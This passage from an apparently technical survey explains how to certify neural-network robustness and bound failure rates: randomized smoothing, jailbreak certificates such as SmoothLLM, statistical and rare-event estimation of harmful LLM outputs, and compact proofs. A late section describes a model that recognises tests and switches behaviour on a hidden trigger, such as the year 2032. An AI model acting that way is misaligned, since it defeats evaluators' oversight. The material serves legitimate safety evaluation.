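The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, uses the same argument. Here the two distributions are the Gaussians before and after the attack.

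Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat cut is a possible base classifier and its answer changes just beyond R. If f is a flat cut between two classes, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For other base classifiers, g may be more robust than R suggests.

### Sampling, certifying and abstaining

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly. The task resembles the counting problem that Marzari and colleagues proved #P-complete. Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling instead:

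1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the guess appears.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the guess and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh samples because the class that came out ahead in the first set is likely to be over-represented there. At a confidence level of 99.9%, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g's answer can change, so someone who certifies 1,000 inputs can expect up to about one false certificate.

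Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is below 1. For n = 100,000 this caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class on every input and the true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 agreeing samples (Cohen and colleagues put it at roughly 100,000, but their formula gives the larger number), and 5σ takes about 24 million. The number of samples needed grows roughly like exp(R²/2σ²), so smoothing also requires exponential computation when R is large compared with σ. The alternative is to raise σ, but too much noise makes the image unrecognisable.

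Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A separate routine, which predicts a class without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies. It runs f on the copies and returns the top class if it leads the runner-up by a statistically significant margin; otherwise it abstains. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

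An attacker can raise these rates with a change slightly shorter than R, which may leave the top class with barely more than half of the probability. The theorem guarantees that the true g still returns the right class, but the prediction routine can no longer determine which class is ahead and will usually abstain. Certification protects a system from a changed answer but not from an abstention, so a system that has to act on every input needs a safe way to handle abstentions.

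### Which hardness smoothing avoids

The theorem makes no assumption about f, so f can have any architecture and any number of parameters, and the certifier only has to run it. This does not contradict the hardness results, because those concern f itself and the certificate concerns g.

A one-dimensional example shows how different the certified radii of f and its smoothed version can be. Suppose f returns A everywhere except on the narrow band from 0.1 to 0.101, where it returns B. At x = 0, the true certified radius of f is 0.1. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x lands in the band with probability about 0.0008, so p is about 0.9992 and the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.58. An exact verifier of f would have to find the band, but the band barely affects the smoothed classifier because almost all noisy copies fall outside it.

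A certificate for g therefore gives no evidence that f has no violations nearby. In high dimensions, f could have a violation very close to every test image and still classify nearly all noisy copies correctly. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs f many times per answer.

### Results on ImageNet

The radius is large only if f classifies noisy images reliably, which ordinary networks do not do, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On this scale, a change of length 1 can move one pixel value across its whole range, or move 1,000 of them by 8/255 each.

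*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) made it possible to use an ordinary pretrained classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together serve as f, so the theorem still applies. The first denoisers were custom-trained, but in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced them with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model trains on images multiplied by √a and mixed with noise of variance 1 − a, for many values of a. To use it for smoothing, one picks the value at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a, and denoises it in a single step. The usual method of denoising in many small random steps produces sharper images, but it tends to add details that were not in the original, and classifiers do worse on the results.

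Even a single denoising step leaves an error equal to σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore trained the classifier on noise chosen to make this error as misleading as possible. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
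|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| diffusion denoiser, pretrained classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard cases (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so a figure such as 64% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The evidence that their training helps is stronger, because they compared their method with Carlini and colleagues' method with fine-tuning on the same dataset and the same number of images, and theirs scored 1 to 7 points higher at every radius. Jang and Kim (2024) had claimed the best results of any denoised smoothing method at all ℓ2 radii in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning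 of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, but Hedayatnia and colleagues did not compare against their method on ImageNet.

No single classifier achieves a whole row of the table, because each figure comes from the noise level that works best at that radius. Carlini and colleagues used σ = 0.25 for radius 0.5. With 10,000 samples per image, they could certify a radius of at most about 0.8 at this noise level, so the same classifier scores 0% at radius 1. With σ = 1 they could certify a radius of 3, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 60.0%. The classifier alone, without noise, reaches 88.6%.

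An operator must choose the noise level σ either once in advance or separately for each image. Choosing per image is risky because an attacker might alter the image in a way that changes the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by smoothing the choice as well. One smoothed model picks σ and certifies a radius within which the choice stays the same. A second classifies the image with that σ and certifies a radius for the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add up. The procedure takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

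On ImageNet, this method had higher certified accuracy than the previous method for choosing noise per image at radii of 0.5 to 1.5, with 48.0% against 41.0% at radius 1. A fixed σ = 0.5 did better than both at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, reaching 52.4% at radius 1, but its certified accuracy fell to 0% at radius 2, where the new per-image method reached 17.0%. So far, per-image noise covers a wider range of radii but has lower certified accuracy at the smaller ones.

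Work published in 2026 tries to avoid the computation that sampling requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linearised version of the model and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it also reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. A gain that large needs checking, because the smoothing theorem requires a true lower bound on p, and a linearised model supplies one only if the linearisation error is also bounded. Sampling is also unnecessary for networks built so that their output cannot change faster than their input. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, with deterministic certificates.

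### Small changes to every pixel

The ℓ2 norm suits Gaussian noise, but many attacks and most of the image benchmarks in the previous section limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Smoothing does poorly under the ℓ∞ norm. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has d = 150,528 inputs. If each input changes by s, the ℓ2 norm of the change is s√d, or about 388s. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about 0.0026. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover changing every pixel value by one step.

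The limit of 8/255 common for CIFAR-10 would correspond to an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 samples, the radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel value.

Other kinds of noise do not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a large class of distributions that add independent, identically distributed noise to each coordinate. For the ℓs norm with s > 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/s), which becomes 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows more generally that no smoothing technique that uses only p can certify non-trivial accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d. *Towards Evading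 the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work by Blum and colleagues and several other groups as support for the view that, for a given noise distribution, the certifiable radius vanishes as the dimension grows.

Cohen and colleagues pointed out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. This should recover part of the loss, but the gain seems limited in practice. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* found that the ℓ1 radii with non-trivial certified accuracy were of the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which has only 3,072 inputs per image.

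A certifier could also measure more than p. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses samples from a second noise distribution to narrow down what f might be. An earlier algorithm computed many statistics of the base classifier and certified larger radii than methods that use p alone, but it was 100 times slower.

### Certificates for text and prompts

The worst-case argument works for any random change to the input, so it also applies to text, where Gaussian noise makes no sense. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) restates the argument as a fractional knapsack problem to handle inputs that mix different types of data. The worst f has a fixed total probability p of answering A, and it assigns A first to the noisy inputs that the attack makes relatively rarest. For text, the noise randomly changes or hides characters or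 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), and the guarantee covers a number of edits instead of a distance.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this to a classifier that labels prompts as safe or harmful. It separates a prompt's structural tokens from its N semantic ones, keeps a random k of the semantic tokens, and takes a vote over many such samples. If an attacker has modified r semantic tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

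C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Such a sample looks the same before and after the attack, so the attack can lower p by at most 1 minus this chance. The verdict is safe from change as long as p stays above ½.

If a prompt has 100 semantic tokens and each sample keeps 10, the chance that a sample contains none of 3 modified tokens is about 0.73, so p has to exceed 0.77. With 6 modified tokens p has to exceed 0.98, and with 7 no certificate is possible, even if the classifier never errs on the samples. Keeping only 5 tokens raises the maximum to 12 modified tokens, but the classifier then has to recognise a harmful request from 5 tokens out of 100. The certificate covers replacing up to R semantic tokens with any others. It does not cover adding or removing tokens or changing the structural ones, because the calculation holds N and the structural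 tokens fixed. It also covers only the label, not the text a language model would generate.

SmoothLLM, a better-known defence, does deal with generated text, but its certificate is much weaker. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It runs the language model on several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak succeeded. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states the certificate for a prompt that consists of a request followed by an adversarial suffix. The certificate assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more characters of the suffix change. One can then use the lengths of the prompt and the suffix to calculate the chance that a single copy defeats the attack, and from that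 the chance that the vote does. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, at least half of 10 copies do so with probability 99.4%.

This certificate gives the probability that SmoothLLM defeats one particular suffix, provided that the suffix is as fragile as assumed, and does not cover a whole set of edits. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. It tested GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, and PAIR, which works at the level of meaning. The success rates of both attacks fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a milder one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters change, and estimates the rates from data. The resulting probability is more realistic for attacks that resemble the tested ones. A jailbreak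 that survives typing errors violates the milder assumption too, whereas the token certificate holds against any attacker who stays within the permitted edits.

### Outside the ball, and wrong from the start

Even a valid certificate covers only a small neighbourhood of one input. A person would hardly notice if every pixel of an ImageNet photograph were brightened by 5 steps out of 255, yet this change has length 7.6, far outside every radius in the table. The smoothed model may well classify the brighter photograph correctly, but the certificate for the original does not show this.

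A deployed system receives inputs that nobody has certified, so it would have to run the certification on each one as it arrives. The result would be informative even if an attacker had already altered the input. If g's answer is constant within distance R of the altered image, and the original lies within that distance, then g gives both images the same answer, so the attack did not change the answer. But certification takes 10,000 or more runs of the base classifier per input, which is hard to do with a large model.

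The algorithm never uses the correct label, so it can certify a wrong answer with a large radius. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' classifier failed to give a correct answer on 17.2% of unaltered images. On another 11.7%, it was right but had no certificate at radius 0.5. Similarly, if a filter for harmful prompts labels a dangerous request as safe, a certificate guarantees that it will also label lightly edited versions as safe.

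## Statistical guarantees: from every input to most inputs

A smoothing certificate covers every small change to a single input, whereas a statistical guarantee covers a distribution of inputs but allows a small share of them to fail. The guarantee is that the failure probability is at most p, at confidence level 1 − α, where α is the largest accepted chance that an unrepresentative test sample produces a false bound.

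### How many clean runs a bound requires

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs and sees no violation. If the failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

and it would be smaller still if failures were more common. The tester can claim a bound of p once e^(−pn) is at most α, which requires

n ≈ ln(1/α)/p

| Bound on the failure probability | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
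|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, which is a hundredfold difference in failures. If the sample contains failures, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which generalises the same calculation. One failure raises the number of runs needed at 95% confidence from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

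On the small two-input network, the property "y ≤ 1.999" is false, for example at (1, 0). With uniformly distributed inputs, y exceeds 1.999 with probability about 0.00025, because nearly all the violations have x1 above 0.9995. A test with 1,000 samples finds no violations 78% of the time. The tester would then correctly claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.003, but would be wrong to claim that the property always holds.

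A confidence level applies to one bound at a time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified 50 prompts at 99% confidence each, using a million samples per prompt and about two weeks on eight GPUs, and explicitly does not claim 99% confidence for all 50 jointly. The 50 error probabilities add up to 50%, so the guaranteed joint confidence is only 50%. Choosing the best of many candidates causes the same problem, because the best result may be due to chance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) selects a prompt for a guardrail, a language model that decides which inputs to block. To account for the selection, it computes the bound for each of N candidates with an allowed error of α/N instead of α. With 100 candidates at 95% confidence, ln(1/α) rises from 3.0 to 7.6, so the test needs about 2.5 times as many clean runs.

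### Where the hardness disappears and where it returns

Sampling is easy if a fixed additive error is good enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of violations among n samples lies within η of the failure probability, at confidence 1 − α, if

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2η²)

For η = 0.01 at 95% confidence, this requires about 18,400 samples. That number does not depend on the network's size or input dimension, so sampling avoids the exponential computation of exact verification.

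But an additive error of 0.01 is too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Estimating a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million if p is one in a million.

In the worst case, distinguishing a tiny failure probability p from zero is as hard as finding a violation. Suppose a network encodes a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, a satisfying assignment counts as a violation, and each input is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, p is 2^−100, or about 10^−30. If none does, p is zero. A fast method that could always tell these cases apart would solve 3-SAT. Always estimating p to within a constant factor is just as hard, because such an estimate can be zero only if p is zero. Marzari and colleagues showed that exact counting is at least as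 hard. The clean-run bound takes little computation because it doesn't establish that p is zero.

### Stopping early

A tester who only wants to know whether the failure probability p is below a threshold θ can often stop sampling early. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO, a tool that answers "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − α. If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable. PROVERO first runs tests that need few samples but can only recognise values of p far from θ. If these are inconclusive, it halves the intervals used in the tests and runs them again. It divides α among the tests so that the total error probability is at most α.

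For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and 99% confidence, Baluta and colleagues calculate that plain estimation needs 55 million samples. If the true probability is 0.3, PROVERO can return "no" after 4,246 samples. When the true probability is very close to θ, PROVERO does not reduce the number of samples needed.

The tests of PROVERO covered 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units. The property was that changing an image slightly, within a set limit, leaves its label unchanged, and the samples were random changes within that limit. PROVERO needed 27 to 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation, depending on the dataset and settings. This somewhat overstates its advantage, since Hoeffding's inequality would cut the number of samples plain estimation needs to a sixth. PROVERO also gave answers for networks on which ERAN, a relaxation-based verifier, timed out. But a "yes" from PROVERO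 still allows a small share of the changed images to get a different label, which a "yes" from ERAN rules out. PROVERO's guarantee assumes only that the samples are independent.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure in stages. It needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to a violation. For "y ≤ 1.999" on the small network, y itself can serve:

1. Draw 1,000 uniform inputs and keep the top tenth, which have y above about 1.63.
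2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes y below 1.63. The copies are then roughly a random sample of all inputs with y above 1.63.
3. Repeat. The next two levels are about 1.96 and 1.996.
4. Of the inputs with y above 1.996, about a quarter exceed 1.999.

The estimate is the product of these shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00025. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure probability would take nine levels with a share of 0.1 each, instead of billions of samples.

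Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this to 500 properties of a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Plain sampling missed 8 of these even with ten billion samples per property, while splitting found violations of all 172. Splitting typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. It also estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328 properties, which always hold.

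Splitting assumes that the random steps explore each level thoroughly and that the score rises as inputs approach a failure. If the violations lie on an isolated spike, the samples move towards higher scores elsewhere and never reach it. Webb and colleagues stop the procedure and return zero once the running estimate falls below a cut-off, about 10^−109 in one experiment. A result of zero is not a certificate, because the cut-off applies to the estimate and does not bound the true failure probability.

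Several groups adapted such methods to language models in 2026. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive levels to estimate probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead split unfinished responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically moving the sampling budget towards those that the model's internal representations suggest are most likely to end in the failure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt rare-event methods from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

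### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution Q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference. If P is the original distribution and h(x) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

failure probability = average of h(x)·P(x)/Q(x) over samples x from Q

On the small network, Q could draw x1 uniformly from [0.99, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. Each sample then has weight 1/200, and about 5% of the samples violate "y ≤ 1.999". With 1,000 samples, the tester sees about 50 violations and estimates the probability of a violation as 0.05/200 = 0.00025.

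Q has to cover every failure that P can produce. If Q drew x1 only from [0.9, 0.99], the estimate would be zero. Even when Q covers all failures, it can sample some so rarely that a typical test misses them and gives an estimate that is too low, with little reported uncertainty.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model's random response to a fixed prompt is harmful. They sampled responses from Q, an unsafe version of the same model. To make Q, they took the difference between the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model generated text. To keep Q close to the original model, they could blend in the original's token probabilities or switch back to the original partway through a response.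 A second language model judged which responses were harmful.

On 313 harmful requests and five models, the estimates generally agreed with plain sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a probability of about 10^−4, 500 samples could be enough. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples, so it cannot validate much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10^−12 reported for one request. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge can make mistakes.

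*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model fails by extrapolating from mixtures of the model and an unsafe version of it. In a comment on the post, a reader points out that this estimate can be too low if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model's rare insults use the word "buffoon" and the unsafe version's use "numbskull". Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation can put the rate of insults at one in a million even if "buffoon" is much more common than that.

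### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a guarantee about the next input. The tester collects n calibration examples with known answers and gives each a score that is high when the model does badly on the correct answer. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − p)⌉

For a new input, the model returns every answer whose score is at most the threshold. This set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − p.

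The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. With 99 calibration examples and p = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the new score exceeds it with probability at most 0.05. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one distribution but fails when the distribution drifts over time.

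The guarantee holds on average over inputs and calibration sets, so the error rate can be far above p for some kinds of input. If p is below 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n and the set must contain every possible answer, so a useful guarantee of at most one error in a million requires about a million labelled examples.

A set of answers is awkward for generated text, so a related method, conformal risk control, can be used to decide when the model should abstain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this on several tasks. With one kind of bound, 47 of 51 certificates came from tasks with JSON (structured data) output. For extracting names, answering questions and classifying text, the method could certify almost nothing at error rates of 10% or less. A 14-billion-parameter model met a 10% target on JSON by answering 65% of the inputs, with no errors. On a name-extraction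 task with a 40% target, it answered 97% of the inputs and got 25.8% of those wrong. Abstaining helps only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

The same statistics apply when each sample is a prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) draws 300 prompts per task, computes guaranteed bounds on a language model's behaviour for each one, and uses those bounds to classify the prompt as risky or not. It then uses the results to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. On a privacy task with adversarial contexts, at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence. Proving that a model is unsafe takes few samples when failures are this common. If all 300 prompts had been safe, the upper bound on the risky share would still have been 1%.

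Such guarantees are weaker for conversations because a failure can happen at any turn. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before, then all 20 turns of a conversation are safe with probability at least 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups conversation states into modes and bounds the risk within each mode and at each transition, to slow this decline. The method has to find the worst path through the modes, and its bound relies on assumptions about how the safety margin changes from turn to turn.

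### Forecasting failures the test did not contain

None of these bounds can go far below 1/n without further assumptions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add an assumption about the shape of the tail. For each test query, they compute the elicitation probability q, the chance that a random response shows the unwanted behaviour. The value of q is informative even if no sampled response shows that behaviour.

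They convert q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ should roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The highest score among n deployment queries should be close to the one that a single query in n exceeds, so setting S = 1/n gives the forecast

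ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in n then adds the same amount to the score. For example, if the line gives q = 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000, the forecast is about 4.6% for 10,000 and 13% for 100,000.

The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal baseline. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Among misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

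Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful response takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each and used 30% of the results to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, with good agreement. But the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the experiment does not test whether the predictions hold for new kinds of request.

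In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. One possible cause is that a kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, so the straight line describes only the other prompts.

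To fix this, they fine-tune the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, on a language model guarding a password and an agent avoiding traps in a grid world, the squared forecast error fell by factors of 60 and 14. On the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible, the median improvement on one small model was a factor of 3.3. The fine-tuning still needs a training set that contains the rare kinds of input, and the extrapolated value is still a forecast with no confidence level.

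### When deployment differs from the test

All these methods describe the distribution the tester sampled from. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a certificate about a model that judges another model's text holds for one generator, one system prompt, one set of sampling parameters and one distribution of prompts. Changing any of them requires a new calculation, which for a fixed judge takes one pass over a fresh labelled sample.

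Without a fresh sample, the tester can still bound the failure probability in deployment if no input is more than c times as likely there as in the test. The bound is then cp. This is one reason tiny probabilities matter, since a bound of one in a billion rises only to one in a million when c = 1,000. Conformal prediction has a similar extension, which weights each calibration example by how much more or less likely it is in deployment.

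The value of c is hard to know. If deployment contains inputs that could not occur in the test, c is infinite. On the small network, a shift to inputs with x1 = 1 and any x2 raises the failure probability from 0.00025 to 1. Another bound is p + t, where t is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. But if t is 1%, the bound is at least 1%, even if the test found no failures.

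### Users who search for failures

A user who searches for failures can choose inputs after seeing how the model responds, so no distribution fixed in advance describes those inputs. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes with an estimated probability of about one in a million. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question, the highest estimate was 19%.

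Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer, even if that answer is unlikely on any single attempt. A response with probability 10^−4 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each of the 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

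One reply is to include attacks in the test distribution, which the certificate for judges allows. The resulting bound covers those attacks at their tested frequency, but an attacker can invent others or use the most effective one every time. Another reply is that rare failures may be hard to find. Baluta and colleagues measured the largest change to an image at which random sampling still finds almost no violations. The size of this change had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the size that two standard attacks needed. This makes sampling useful for comparing networks, but it does not bound what an attacker can do. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, since the violations may have a probability below the cut-off or even exactly zero.

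### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave well only when it is being tested. Hilton (2025) describes such a model in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies mechanistic explanations of neural networks. The model infers the current year from its input, behaves normally until the year is 2032 and then does something completely different. Testers can change the dates in news articles to simulate 2032, but a capable model may notice other inconsistencies and recognise the test. The true failure probability on the test distribution may then be zero. The certificate would be correct at any confidence level but would give no information about how the model behaves in 2032.

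Testing on real user traffic removes the clues that let a model recognize an artificial test, and Jones and colleagues suggest collecting such inputs through small beta tests. But traffic from 2026 contains no evidence that the year is 2032, so testing on it can't reveal how a model would respond to such evidence.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that are hard to fake, such as the name of the president, so that a few of the resulting articles might convince the model. If only one in a trillion does, sampling will almost certainly miss it. Splitting may not help either, because the trigger need not give any warning. It could be an input whose hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, begins with a long string of zeros. Attackers can plant backdoors that work the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore calls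 for methods that estimate the probability of a failure without having to find an input that causes it.

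## Compact proofs and the difficulty of proving that structure is absent

A compact proof shows that a model answers correctly on at least a given share of all inputs, weighted by how likely each one is. This bounds the model's failure probability with certainty, while random testing bounds it only at some confidence level. The claim is weaker than what exact verification aims for, since the model may fail on the other inputs.

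If the number of inputs is finite, one can always prove such a claim by brute force, running the model on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but can take a great deal of computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. Compact proofs fall between these extremes. They save computation by using knowledge of how the model works. This knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's algorithm from its weights.

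### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that output the largest of K integers between 0 and 63. The main experiments used K = 4, which allows 64^4, or about 16.8 million, input sequences, few enough to check by brute force. The 151 models, trained from different random seeds, got 99.92% of all sequences right on average.

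Each model has one layer with a single attention head, which computes a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so the largest number usually dominates the average. The head then raises the output score of the numbers it attends to. A direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output has little effect.

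Each proof consists of a program that computes a number b from the weights and a theorem that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The record of running the program makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the team measured length in arithmetic operations. They measured tightness as b divided by the true accuracy. They compared 102 strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of shorter proofs.

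The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Such an average is most extreme when as much weight as possible falls on one value, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases therefore grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64) instead of its K-th power. The shorter proofs merge more cases. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, they can treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the worst case for that group.

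| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Subcubic, approximating the attention scores and the direct path | 61.0% | 2^21 |
| The same, with the cheapest bounds on the approximation errors | 28.3% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The last two proofs have much looser bounds than the plain subcubic one. They take almost as many operations overall, because Gross and colleagues found ways to check the other steps with fewer operations but not the copying step.

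The advantage over brute force grows with K. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

For a safety claim, the failure probability is more informative than the accuracy. At K = 4, the cubic proof shows that the failure probability is at most 4.7%, but the true value is about 0.08%, nearly 60 times lower. By the formula in the previous section, 64 test runs without a failure would support the same bound at 95% confidence. The proof establishes more than those runs, because it identifies groups of sequences on which the model is always right. It therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy for any other distribution over the same sequences, although that bound is 0% if the distribution contains only sequences outside these groups. The proofs also treat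 the weights as real numbers, so accounting for rounding errors remains future work.

### Shorter proofs and understanding

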